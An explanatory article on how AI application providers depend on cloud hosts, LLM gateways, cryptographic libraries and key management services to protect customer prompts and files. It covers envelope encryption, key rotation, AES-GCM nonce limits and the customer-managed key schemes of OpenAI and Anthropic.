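# How AI application providers depend on key management services, cryptographic libraries and orchestration tools

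## What does an AI application provider depend on to protect customer data?

An AI application provider is a company that sells a product built around a language model, such as a coding assistant or a tool for searching contracts. Customers enter prompts, upload files, and often provide passwords or access tokens so the product can act for them. The provider promises to keep this data confidential, and relies largely on components that other people wrote or run to do so.

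An upstream dependency is a service or piece of software that a provider relies on but does not control. Some are services run by other companies, such as the cloud host that rents out the servers. Others are software packages that the provider's engineers download and run. A package usually needs other packages, called transitive dependencies, which are often installed without anyone at the provider choosing them.

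The companies a provider depends on are easier to identify than the software packages, because providers that handle personal data for business customers commonly publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that process the data for them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, called such a list a loose "view source" for a company's infrastructure, after the browser command that shows the code behind a web page. Two makers of AI code editors, Cursor and Zed, have disclosed enough to trace most of a request's path.

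### Encryption and signatures

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which cannot be read without a key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The usual algorithm is AES, and AES-256 is the version with a 256-bit key. Symmetric encryption is fast, but both sides need the key before they can start. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by giving each party two mathematically linked keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Because public-key methods are slow, most systems use them to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the data with that key.

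A digital signature also relies on a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a short value from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that this holder produced the value and that nobody has altered the file since. A valid signature doesn't show that the file is harmless, since attackers who take over the signing machine could use it to sign a harmful file.

Data in transit is moving across a network, data at rest is stored on a disk or in a backup, and data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* makes typical commitments for the first two states. It commits to encrypting data at rest with AES-256 and data in transit with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The TLS commitment also covers traffic between OpenAI and its own service providers. Data in use is harder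 to protect because a program generally has to decrypt data before working on it.

### One file and one prompt

Suppose a customer uploads a contract to an AI application and asks for its termination clauses. The browser first opens a TLS connection, and the server presents a certificate that contains the site's public key and is signed by a certificate authority (an organisation that browser makers trust to vouch for websites). The browser checks the signature, and the two machines then agree on a symmetric key and encrypt everything that follows. At this step the provider relies on the authority to issue certificates only to a site's real owner, and on a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL to do the mathematics correctly.

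The encrypted connection may end sooner than the customer supposes. According to Cursor's *安全* ("Security"), in the version online in April 2026, the network company Cloudflare sits in front of parts of the service as a reverse proxy, a server that receives traffic and passes it on, and Cloudflare sees customers' code. TLS protects each leg of the journey, with plaintext at the joint between them. (The current English page, Cursor's *Security*, no longer carries the supplier list, which Cursor has moved to a separate portal.)

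The request then reaches a container, which bundles an application's code with the libraries it needs and runs in isolation from other containers. Containers on the same machine normally share an operating-system kernel, however. A busy provider runs many containers across many machines and uses a cluster orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, to place and restart them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's annual survey (CNCF, 2026) found that 82% of container users run Kubernetes in production. It also found that 66% of organisations that host generative models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference (running a trained model to produce answers). CNCF hosts the Kubernetes project and has an interest in these numbers, though it also reports that 44% of organisations do not yet run AI workloads on Kubernetes. Organisations that do run them there rely on Kubernetes to start the right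 code and to give each container only the credentials meant for it.

The contract is in plaintext inside the container. The application has to combine it with the conversation so far and its own instructions to build the final prompt. Cursor builds the prompt on its own servers, so requests pass through its backend even when customers supply their own key for the model, as Cursor notes in *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

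Special hardware can narrow this exposure. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, describe confidential computing as encrypting data while a computer processes it in memory. The industry definition in *Confidential computing*, a page from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that the work must happen in an "attested" environment, where the hardware can prove to an outsider which code is running. The protection is incomplete. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* describes the 2026 TDXRay attack, in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted virtual machine. They did this without breaking the encryption, by watching which parts of the processor's cache were accessed by the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units.

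To get the prompt to a model, many providers use an LLM gateway, software that routes requests to one or more model companies and holds the credentials for them. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* has the open-source LiteLLM down as a common choice among those who host their own, and LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* sets out the sequence:

1. The application presents a "virtual key". The gateway looks the key up in a cache, or in its database if the cache has no entry, and checks that it is valid and within budget.
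2. The gateway applies rate limits to the key, the user, the team and the server as a whole.
3. A router picks one of several interchangeable deployments of the model. If the call fails it retries on another, and if the retries fail it can fall back to a different group of models.
4. The gateway translates the request into the chosen company's format and sends it.

Much of the gateway's appeal comes from virtual keys, which a provider can issue and revoke without exposing the real credentials. *Gateway Overview*, the documentation for a similar product named any-llm-gateway, lists this benefit near the top. The drawback is that a single program reads every prompt and holds the credentials for every model account.

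The industry calls both Kubernetes and LiteLLM "orchestration" tools, but they do different jobs. A cluster orchestrator such as Kubernetes assigns programs to machines. A gateway such as LiteLLM routes text to models, and agent frameworks such as LangChain also link several model calls together, fetching documents or calling outside tools in between. Gateways and agent frameworks handle the text of prompts, while Kubernetes can do its work without processing it.

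The model company must also read the prompt to answer it, so encryption protects the contract only on its way there. After that, the provider relies on legal terms. Cursor has "zero data retention" agreements with several model companies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines the promise to mean that OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing an eligible customer's request. Such terms can change. In August 2026, Anthropic was requiring business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later said it would soften the rule.

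Cursor may send background and summarisation tasks to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google regardless of which model the customer has picked, unless the customer has blocked this. The model companies also have their own suppliers. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) contains six cloud infrastructure companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, as well as Okta for user authentication and Snowflake for data warehousing. The contract may end up on a machine whose owner has no agreement with either the customer or the application provider.

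When the answer comes back, the application stores the file and the conversation, often with another company. Zed uses DigitalOcean to host its application database, Axiom to handle logs and Sentry to monitor errors, according to its *Subprocessor List* (2026). The provider trusts the database host to keep other tenants out. Logs need watching because one careless line of code can copy prompts into them. Cursor also uses a company named Turbopuffer to store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture the meaning of a passage so that software can search for it. Cursor concedes that an attacker who broke into that database could learn something about customers' code.

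The database should hold only encrypted data on disk, and the master key needed to decrypt it should be kept elsewhere, in a key management service (KMS). This is a cloud service that stores master keys and uses them for authorised callers without releasing them. Under the usual scheme, envelope encryption, the storage system keeps an encrypted data key beside the data and sends it to the KMS to be decrypted. Google Cloud's *Default encryption* (2024) describes how this works inside Google. The storage system sends the encrypted data key to a service named Keystore, which checks that this storage system may use the master key before returning the decrypted data key. The storage system then decrypts the file. The provider depends on the key service to refuse all other callers. A thief who steals the disks can't read the data, but an attacker who controls the application can request the file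 through it and receive it decrypted.

### The packages underneath

Subprocessor lists leave out nearly all of the software a provider depends on. The cryptographic library OpenSSL, for example, is not listed because it is not a firm that processes data. Programmers distribute such libraries as packages through registries like PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. SLSA's *Build*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, describes a registry as mapping a changeable package name to a fixed file. Anyone who can alter that mapping controls what the next person to install the package receives.

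A build pipeline is an automated system that tests source code, combines it with its dependencies and publishes the result. To do this, it stores credentials for registries and often for the provider's live servers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an attacker who gets into the pipeline can publish malicious code with a valid signature, because the legitimate system signs it. Their example is LiteLLM, whose pipeline attackers used in early 2026 to publish a backdoored release.

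Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, also tried to measure how much software of this kind an AI system contains. They began with the roles the system has to fill, such as a vector store or a training orchestrator, and used a language model to help propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they checked that every role had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version.

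| Measured item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open-source projects in the stack | 48 |
| Dependencies the projects declare | 4,664 |
| Packages after following dependencies of dependencies | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Further lines that arrive through dependencies | 309 million |
| Total lines of code | about 392 million |

For every line of code that someone selected, nearly four unselected lines came with it. Shared infrastructure (container tools, build systems, monitoring) accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million selected lines, and a flaw in it can affect data collection, training and model serving.

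For an ordinary application provider, it seems safest to read these numbers as an order of magnitude. The provider depends on thousands of packages, far more than its staff could read. The total is too high for a company that only calls someone else's model, because it includes software for collecting data and training models, and much of the code in a large package may never execute. But Cesarano and Monperrus also left out what programs need only while running, such as graphics-chip drivers, and did not follow transitive dependencies for components written in C and C++. OpenSSL is written in C, so the count is least complete for cryptography. It also excludes hosted services such as a KMS.

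### From a chain of trust to a graph

Security specialists often speak of a "chain of trust", in which trust in each link depends on the one before it, so one bad link undermines every later link. NIST's glossary entry *Chain of trust* gives several meanings. In one, each piece of software in a computer's start-up sequence measures the next piece before handing over control. In another, each participant in a supply chain adequately protects the products and services it passes on. Website certificates follow the same pattern. A browser trusts a root authority, the root authority signs an intermediate's certificate, and the intermediate signs the website's.

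SLSA models a software supply chain as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows, with no route leading from a point back to itself. Many arrows can meet at one point. A simple chain, in which each component has one neighbour on either side and a reviewer can check them in order, accurately describes a start-up sequence or a single certificate, but it is misleading for an AI provider's suppliers. Zed, for example, offers hosted models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but these suppliers are not all independent, because OpenAI rents capacity from Google. Zed and OpenAI also both use Cloudflare for network services, so a failure at Cloudflare could reach a Zed customer both directly and through OpenAI. Switching to another supplier's model would remove only the route through OpenAI.

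Dependencies between companies can be circular, so that a company is among its own suppliers' suppliers. OpenAI uses Cloudflare as a subprocessor, and Cloudflare (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as subprocessors for its AI Gateway. Microsoft supplies OpenAI with cloud infrastructure, and in June 2026 it added OpenAI as a subprocessor for certain Copilot services, as Berry (2026) reported in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*. This doesn't necessarily mean that any single request travels in a circle.

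The key management service also depends on other systems. As Google Cloud describes it, Keystore must identify a caller before deciding whether to unlock a key, so it depends on whatever system verifies callers' identities. Another service, Root Keystore, holds the master key that protects Keystore's contents. The root key above that master key exists only in the memory of a limited number of dedicated machines and in a backup on secure hardware, kept in physical safes that a few employees can open.

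Keystore also creates its keys with Tink, Google's common cryptographic library, and the storage systems use Tink to create the keys that encrypt the data. Google shares one library so that a small team of cryptographers can write and review it, and nobody else has to write their own cryptography. However, a serious flaw in Tink could weaken both the encrypted files and Keystore, which protects their keys, at the same time.

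## How does a key management service protect stored prompts and files?

An encrypted file, such as a customer's contract saved by an AI application, is only as safe as the key that decrypts it. If the provider kept that key in a settings file beside the data, anyone who copied the disk would probably copy the key too. The master key is therefore kept in a key management service (KMS), such as Amazon's AWS KMS, Google's Cloud KMS or Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. The details below come from Amazon's and Google's descriptions of their own systems.

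### Hardware and the key hierarchy

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses keys internally. The US government's FIPS 140 programme grades cryptographic hardware and software. At Level 3, a device must wipe its unprotected keys if someone opens its covers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses HSMs validated at that level.

In AWS KMS, web-facing servers receive and check requests, and a fleet of HSMs behind them does the cryptography. AWS says the service has no mechanism for exporting a master key in plaintext, and several employees must act together to administer the HSMs.

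Any single device can fail, so the service also needs copies of the keys outside the hardware. It encrypts those copies under further keys, creating a hierarchy. AWS's *Keys* describes a scheme in which each customer's master key relies on a 256-bit "HSM backing key". A "domain key", shared among the HSMs of one region, encrypts the backing keys for storage. An HSM in that region can then load a backing key, use it and discard it.

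Google Cloud customers get an HSM only if they choose one. *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a "software" protection level, at which ordinary servers do the calculations with BoringCrypto, a Google cryptographic library validated at Level 1. At the HSM level, the device creates the key and encrypts it under a regional wrapping key before sending it out. Cloud KMS then encrypts it again with its own master key, which it fetches from Keystore. Someone who breaks into a Cloud KMS server could read a software key, which has to be in the server's memory while in use, but not an HSM key, which is readable only inside the device.

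### Envelope encryption step by step

An application can only request operations on the master key, and these are the ones that matter most for stored data, under AWS's names:

| Operation | The application sends | The KMS returns |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | A small piece of plaintext | The ciphertext |
| Decrypt | A ciphertext | The plaintext |
| GenerateDataKey | The name of a master key | A new data key, in plaintext and in encrypted form |
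| GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext | The name of a master key | A new data key in encrypted form only |
| ReEncrypt | A ciphertext and the name of another master key | The same content, encrypted under the other key |

Encrypt and Decrypt are meant for keys and other short values. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a maximum input of 64 KiB, and AWS's limit is 4 KB. Many contracts are larger than either limit, so applications use envelope encryption, in which a data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the file and the master key, called the key encryption key (KEK) in this role, encrypts the DEK.

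Write Enc(K, x; A) for encrypting x under the key K, where A is a label that the encryption protects against alteration but doesn't hide. Dec is the reverse operation. When a customer uploads a contract:

1. The application asks the KMS for a data key under a named KEK, and supplies a label A such as "customer 4417, contract".
2. The KMS generates a random DEK, computes W = Enc(KEK, DEK; A), and returns both DEK and W.
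3. The application computes C = Enc(DEK, file; A) on its own server.
4. The application erases the DEK from memory and stores W next to C.

When the customer later asks a question about the contract:

1. The application sends W and A to the KMS.
2. The KMS checks that this caller may use the KEK, computes DEK = Dec(KEK, W; A), and returns the DEK.
3. The application computes file = Dec(DEK, C; A) and erases the DEK again.

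Google Cloud recommends a slightly different upload, in which the application generates the DEK itself and sends it to the KMS for encryption. Google's Tink library automates this and sends the KMS one request for each item it encrypts, according to Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS*. Neither version sends the file to the KMS.

The KMS also keeps no copy of the DEK or of W. AWS's *Generate data keys* states that the service does not store, manage or track data keys. A provider that loses W therefore loses the file, even if the KEK is intact. The KMS has no list of the files that depend on a KEK, so the provider must keep one.

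### Tying a ciphertext to its purpose

The label A is called additional authenticated data, or the "encryption context" in AWS. It works because both services encrypt with AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which produces the ciphertext and a short authentication tag that depends on the key, the ciphertext and A. During decryption, the software recomputes the tag and returns no plaintext if the new tag differs from the stored one.

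Suppose a bug copies customer 4417's encrypted contract into customer 8802's folder. When customer 8802 opens the folder, the application sends W to the KMS for decryption with the label "customer 8802, contract". The label doesn't match the one used at upload, so the request fails. Without a label, the application would have decrypted the contract and shown it to the wrong company, because it has permission to use the KEK for both customers. Google Cloud's *Additional authenticated data* recommends using this feature to guard against "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks a program into using its permissions on their behalf.

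The protection depends on where the application gets the label. If it takes the customer number from the logged-in session, a misplaced file fails to open. If it reads the number from a record stored beside the file, the bug that moved the file may also have moved the record, in which case the check passes. An article from the security conference organiser RSA Conference lists losing such context as a common failure when services are shared and permissions are broad, and warns that the label doesn't replace access controls.

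### Who may call, and what the log records

To control access, the KMS first identifies the calling program by its credential. Cloud platforms can issue a running program a credential called a workload identity, which is usually short-lived and tied to a role such as "document service". A provider could instead store a password inside the container, but anyone who copied the container's files would then have it.

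In AWS, three kinds of rule determine access to the KEK. A key policy is attached to the KEK and lists who may do what with it. An identity and access management (IAM) policy is attached to a user or role. A grant lets one caller perform particular operations with the key, and AWS's own services often use grants to work with a customer's key. Because any of these can give permission, someone who checks only the key policy can miss a program that holds a grant.

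The rules can also depend on the label. In an example from AWS's *Encryption context*, a key policy allows one application's role to call Decrypt only when the request's context includes that application's name. In another example, a user can generate data keys only when the request is marked "Purpose=Test".

Google Cloud's sequence is similar. Cloud KMS verifies the credential, checks the account's usage quota and any restrictions on region or network, and confirms through the permission system that the caller may use the key. Once all these checks pass, it fetches the key from storage and decrypts it for use.

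Each service can record these requests in an audit log. AWS's log, CloudTrail, shows which KEK a caller used and includes the encryption context in plaintext. AWS therefore tells customers to keep sensitive information out of the context, which is a reason to use a customer number instead of a name. The KMS never handles the file, so a log entry identifies the file only if the application put an identifier in the context. Google's permission system indicates whether a request should be logged, and Cloud KMS queues the entry as it returns the response, so the log can help an investigator afterwards but can't prevent a decryption.

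### Why rotation leaves old data as it was

Providers often promise in their security policies to rotate their master keys, for example once a year. Rotation creates new key material, KEK2, under the same key name as the old version, KEK1. It does not change the stored contract, which still consists of C = Enc(DEK, file; A) and W = Enc(KEK1, DEK; A). The KMS keeps KEK1 so that it can still decrypt W, and it selects the right version automatically.

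AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* states that rotation doesn't replace existing data keys, re-encrypt any data, or protect against the misuse of a data key that someone has already stolen. To stop relying on KEK1, the provider has to decrypt W and encrypt the DEK again under KEK2. This takes little compute because a DEK is only 32 bytes long. But the DEK stays the same, so a thief who has it can still read C. To make the stolen key useless against the stored copy, the provider has to encrypt the file again with a new DEK, which means processing all the data.

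Cloud products differ in how much of this they do on a customer's behalf. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* lists the behaviour by product, for keys that customers manage themselves:

| Product | New data after rotation | Existing data after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Firestore (a database) | New key version | New key version, because Google re-encrypts the DEKs |
| Vector search collections and indexes | New key version | Original key version |
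| Gemini Code Assist's index of a code repository | Original key version | Original key version |

Rotating the key does not change the stored code index. An AI provider may truthfully say it rotates keys every year while its older embeddings remain encrypted under the key version from the day it created the database.

The two companies also disagree somewhat on what rotation is for. Google Cloud's *Key rotation* recommends a regular schedule because it limits how many messages a compromised key version would expose. AWS considers master keys very unlikely to wear out and gives contracts and regulations as the main reason to rotate. Google's argument applies only if the attacker has obtained the master key itself, which is unlikely when the key stays inside an HSM. An attacker who can call Decrypt can read data encrypted under old versions as well as the new one, since the KMS chooses the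 version. As Google also notes, a team that has rehearsed rotation will find an emergency replacement easier.

### How many calls, and how long a data key should last

Google Cloud advises using a new data encryption key (DEK) for every write. If an AI provider encrypts 10 million prompts and files a day, a new DEK for each one means 10 million KMS calls a day, or about 116 a second on average, not counting reads. AWS and Google both limit a customer's request rate, and every call adds a delay.

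Caching DEKs reduces the number of calls to the key management service. If a server requests one DEK an hour, keeps it in memory and uses it for everything that arrives in that hour, it makes 24 calls a day no matter how much it encrypts, and twenty such servers make 480. Reads also need fewer calls when several requested files share a DEK, though a file from last March still needs a call to recover the DEK that encrypted it.

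Reusing each DEK also increases the damage an attacker can do. With 20 servers sharing the load equally, each DEK now protects about 20,800 items and stays in memory for an hour instead of a fraction of a second. An attacker who reads the server's memory can take the DEK and decrypt all of those items without contacting the KMS. The audit log also becomes less detailed, since one entry now covers about 20,800 encryptions.

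Sharing a DEK in this way also goes against Google Cloud's advice never to encrypt two users' data with the same DEK. The provider can fix that by caching a separate DEK for each customer. With 1,000 customers, all active on all 20 servers every hour, it would make 480,000 calls a day, still under 5% of the uncached number. AWS describes another design for its Encryption SDK, a programming library, which gives each message a unique data key and encrypts that key under one derived from a longer-lived "branch key". A server that holds the branch key in memory can protect new data keys without calling the key management service for each one, but the branch key then becomes the main target for attackers.

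A cached DEK must eventually be replaced even if no one steals it. Each AES-GCM encryption uses a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. Software commonly picks 96-bit nonces at random, so the chance of a repeat grows with each encryption. NIST's *SP 800-38D* (2007), the standard for GCM, keeps this chance low by limiting each key to 2^32 encryptions (about 4.3 billion) with random nonces, counted across all the machines that share the key.

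The reason for that number is the "birthday problem", the fact that coincidences in a group become likely sooner than most people expect because the number of pairs grows so fast. Among n encryptions there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^96 chance of sharing a nonce. For n = 2^32 that gives

2^63 ÷ 2^96 = 2^-33,

or roughly 1 in 8.6 billion. NIST requires the probability to be no greater than 2^-32, so the limit satisfies the requirement with a factor of two to spare.

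The limit is strict because using the same key and nonce twice can do a lot of damage. GCM encrypts by combining the plaintext with a stream of bits computed from the key and the nonce, so two files that share both get the same stream. Someone who knows the text of one file can then work out the other, up to the length of the shorter file. NIST also warns that an attacker will probably be able to recover the secret value behind the authentication tags (the "hash subkey"). The attacker can then forge tags for altered files and altered labels, so A no longer protects against misplaced or tampered files.

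AWS instead says that keys that encrypt millions of messages start to produce patterns from which an attacker can discover bits of the key. NIST's explanation seems the better guide for GCM because it identifies a specific failure, which exposes the hash subkey and some plaintext but not the DEK.

At 10 million encryptions a day, a single DEK shared by all the servers would reach NIST's limit after about 429 days. With hourly replacement, even a server handling the entire load would use each DEK only about 417,000 times, roughly one ten-thousandth of what NIST allows. The main benefit of replacing DEKs every hour is therefore to limit how much data a stolen one can decrypt.

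AWS avoids the same problem with the KEK, which encrypts a DEK each time an application asks for a new one. For every encryption, the HSM derives a separate 256-bit key from the backing key instead of using the backing key directly.

Some companies do reach the limit on keys that encrypt data directly. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two public workshops called the limit a significant problem for high-volume systems. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM that works on 256-bit blocks, twice the current size. Its longer nonces would let a system encrypt far more under one key.

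### When an attacker controls an authorised program

All of these mechanisms answer the question of which callers may use a key. They can't establish why a caller wants to use it.

Suppose an attacker gets code running inside the document service, perhaps through a malicious update to one of its packages. The code calls Decrypt with the contract's W and label, using the service's workload identity. The KMS returns the DEK because the credential is valid, the key policy allows the role, and the label matches. The attacker can then decrypt the contract, even though the master key stays in its HSM.

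The log entry for that call has the same caller, key and label as an ordinary read. The volume of requests may still reveal the attacker. If someone has set up an alarm for unusual volume, it should go off when a service that usually makes 50,000 Decrypt calls a day suddenly makes two million. But an attacker can avoid this by waiting and copying each file when a customer opens it. The application has already decrypted the file by then, so the theft adds no calls to the log.

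A provider can limit what a hijacked program can request. A service that only receives uploads needs permission to call GenerateDataKey but not Decrypt, so an attacker inside it could read new files as they arrive but not files already stored. Labels help less here because the document service serves every customer. Its permissions have to cover every customer's label, and the attacker can supply any customer's number.

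AWS says it also allows policies that require programs in its isolated Nitro Enclaves to provide attestation, the hardware proof of which code is running. Such a policy blocks someone who steals the credential and tries to use it from another machine. It doesn't help if the malicious package came in through the provider's own build pipeline, because the provider would then have approved the compromised program to use the key.

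## What does a customer gain by holding the encryption key?

An AI provider that keeps the master key in its own cloud account decides which programs may use it. Some providers let the customer hold the key instead. A customer-managed key is a KEK in the customer's own cloud account that the AI provider may use until the customer withdraws permission. OpenAI calls this Enterprise Key Management (EKM), and Anthropic calls it customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK). In *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, Anthropic promises customers, "You keep full control of the key." That is roughly true, but both designs give the customer only partial control of the data.

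The "customer" is whoever has the account with OpenAI or Anthropic. A law firm that buys ChatGPT Enterprise can hold its own key. If the firm instead buys a contract-search product built on OpenAI's API, the maker of that product is OpenAI's customer and holds the key. That key protects only the data that OpenAI stores, so the product's own database, logs and embeddings need separate protection.

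### OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management

EKM uses envelope encryption. OpenAI says it generates each data encryption key (DEK) and stores the encrypted copy with the file, while the customer's KMS encrypts and decrypts the DEK with a key encryption key (KEK). Customers can also keep the KEK outside their cloud. The cloud KMS then forwards each request to the external key store, and OpenAI doesn't see that step.

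OpenAI needs permission only to call Encrypt and Decrypt, because it makes the DEKs itself. Under OpenAI's instructions for AWS, the customer creates a role with those two permissions on one key, then lets an OpenAI-owned AWS account assume the role. That account serves every EKM customer, so the role also requires an "external ID", the customer's OpenAI organisation number. The ID is meant to stop another OpenAI customer from registering the role as its own.

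OpenAI caches DEKs in memory, but it is unclear how long it uses each one. According to one answer in OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, as it appeared online in June 2026, OpenAI requests a new DEK for encryption every 24 hours and renews its decryption keys every hour. According to another answer, each DEK rotates about every 60 minutes, so a stolen DEK would expose only an hour's data. If the 24-hour figure is right, a stolen DEK could expose a full day's data. The 60-minute figure may come from mistaking the hourly re-check of cached keys for the creation of new ones. A customer whose risk assessment relies on that figure should ask OpenAI which is correct.

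### Anthropic's customer-managed keys

Anthropic's scheme is similar but sets a tighter condition on the key. In Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, the key policy allows Encrypt and Decrypt only when the encryption context (the label that AWS ties to each ciphertext) contains the customer's organisation ID, which guards against mix-ups between customers. Anthropic won't verify a key whose policy lacks this condition. Each verification leaves four access-denied errors in the customer's AWS log, probably because it includes calls that a correct policy should refuse. Anthropic tells customers to expect these errors. It also asks for permission to call DescribeKey, which reads a key's settings.

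Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS* lists two roles that give the equivalent permissions on Google Cloud, one that can encrypt and decrypt and one that can view the key. On Azure, the KEK is an RSA key, and Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Azure Key Vault* limits it to wrapping and unwrapping other keys.

The key does not cover everything. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* lists message content, attached files, tool configuration and backups as encrypted under the customer's key. It lists these as outside it:

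- work in the Workbench, a testing area in Anthropic's web console
- caches, and any data with a lifetime under 24 hours
- activity records, audit logs and telemetry, which stay readable so that customers can meet their compliance duties after revoking a key

The late-November version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says coverage now depends on the product, so a customer can't assume the June list still applies in full.

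In June, Anthropic supported keys only in US regions. By late November, customers could create the key in any commercial AWS region or any Google Cloud KMS location, though Anthropic still recommended US locations for speed. A German company can therefore keep its KEK in Frankfurt, but it can't infer from this where Anthropic stores the encrypted files or processes the plaintext.

| | OpenAI EKM | Anthropic CMEK |
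|---|---|---|
| Key services | AWS, Google Cloud, Azure; Oracle for API projects only | AWS, Google Cloud, Azure |
| What the customer attaches a key to | A ChatGPT Enterprise workspace or an API project | A Claude Platform workspace or a whole Claude Enterprise organisation |
| Permissions on AWS | Encrypt, Decrypt | Encrypt and Decrypt with the organisation's ID in the label; DescribeKey |
| Stored data outside the key | None listed in the overview | Console testing, short-lived data, audit logs and telemetry (June 2026) |
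| Features lost | Alpha and beta features | Managed agents' memory and "dreaming" (June 2026); varies by product |
| Location of the key | No stated limit | Any commercial AWS region or Google Cloud KMS location |
| Time for revocation to take effect | Typically within an hour | Within about an hour |
| Removing the key | Only by starting a new workspace or project | Not possible once attached |

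Anthropic requires a Claude Platform workspace that uses a customer's key to retain data. An organisation on the older zero-data-retention terms must switch the workspace to standard retention before it can attach a key. The key would then protect prompts that Anthropic previously didn't store. For a company that only sends prompts and needs no stored history, zero retention seems the stronger protection.

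### Revoking a key at noon

Suppose a security team learns at 12:00 that someone may be reading the customer's stored conversations at the AI provider, and immediately withdraws the provider's permission to use the customer's KEK. The provider still has some DEKs in memory. Assume that the provider re-checks each DEK with the customer's KMS an hour after the last check, as OpenAI describes.

| Time | Event |
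|---|---|
| 11:10 | The provider decrypts the DEK for conversation A and caches it |
| 11:55 | The provider does the same for conversation B |
| 12:00 | The customer withdraws permission. A file from March, whose DEK is not in memory, becomes unreadable at once |
| 12:10 | The DEK for A comes up for its re-check, the KMS refuses, and A becomes unreadable |
| 12:55 | The same happens to B |
| 13:00 | Every DEK cached before noon has expired |

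If the re-checks are spread evenly over the hour, half the DEKs in memory at noon still work at 12:30. They belong to whatever people were using that morning, so the most active conversations tend to stay readable longest. Reads that use a cached DEK during this hour don't appear in the customer's log, because they make no call to the KMS. Anthropic's cache has the same one-hour limit, and Anthropic warned in June that requests already under way may still succeed.

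OpenAI advises customers to wait an hour before testing whether revocation has worked. API customers can check straight away whether OpenAI's system has registered the change, though the cached keys still take up to an hour to expire. Once revocation takes effect, ChatGPT Enterprise users can't open or search old conversations or use their earlier custom GPTs. API customers lose access to old batch files, stored responses and their fine-tuned models.

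An hour's delay hardly matters to a company that is leaving a supplier, but during a break-in an attacker could copy many conversations in that time.

### How much control this amounts to

A customer that holds its own key gets a log of the key's use that the AI provider can't edit, but that log can be incomplete. Anthropic promises that the customer's cloud will record every operation with the key, but Google Cloud leaves the relevant logs off by default, and Azure doesn't record Anthropic's key operations unless the customer sets up logging. Caching also reduces the number of key operations there are to record, and OpenAI tells customers to expect far fewer requests to the key management service than messages.

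Anthropic partly fills this gap with a separate record of when its employees view a customer's content. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry gives the employee's department and a reason code, such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. Entries can take two business days to arrive. The record covers the Claude API and Claude Code used with an API key, but not Claude Enterprise seats. It also omits automated processing, so an empty record shows that no employee looked at the content, but the model and the safety classifiers will still have processed it.

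The customer can also cut off access without the provider's cooperation. A company that ends its contract normally has to trust the provider to delete every copy of its data, including those in old backups. A customer that holds the KEK can destroy it, which makes all the copies encrypted under that key unreadable. This is the strongest argument for customer-managed keys, and it holds as long as the provider hasn't kept DEKs or plaintext.

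In rare cases, such as an investigation into severely harmful material, Anthropic re-encrypts a copy of the content with a different key so that the investigation can continue whatever the customer does. It records this in the customer's activity feed, but revoking the customer's key afterwards doesn't affect the preserved copy.

The larger limit, which applies to any KMS no matter who holds the key, is that the provider's software can read the customer's prompts and files as long as it has permission to use the key. An attacker who takes over that software can read them too. A customer-managed key therefore gives little protection against an intruder until someone notices the intrusion and the customer withdraws that permission.

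### The risk of losing the key

The AI provider keeps the key safe under default encryption, but a customer-managed key is the responsibility of the customer's cloud administrators, whose mistakes can destroy everything stored under it. Anthropic keeps no copy of the key and can't recover the data if a customer deletes it. OpenAI describes such data as "shredded" and says it has no procedure for backing out of Enterprise Key Management (EKM). Attaching a new key to the old workspace doesn't recover the data, because the old data encryption keys are still encrypted under the old key encryption key.

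AI companies' warnings tend to blur the difference between disabling a key and deleting it. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* describes disabling as temporary and easily undone, and recommends it as the safe alternative to deletion. Cryptographically, a customer who disables a KEK by mistake and re-enables it can decrypt the same DEKs as before. OpenAI nevertheless warns that testing revocation in a live workspace will make its data permanently inaccessible, and recommends using a sandbox. In June, Anthropic also described disabling a key as permanent. In its November wording, it uses "can't recover" only for deleted keys and says only that it can no longer decrypt data under a disabled one. Customers can probably regain access to their data by re-enabling a disabled key, but would be wise not to test this with real data.

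Smaller mistakes can also cut off access. If a customer restricts its KMS to certain network addresses and leaves out Anthropic's, calls from Anthropic fail. Granting permission to the wrong account is worse, because it could let a stranger decrypt the data. Anthropic publishes the exact identity to authorise and tells customers never to accept one sent by email or chat.

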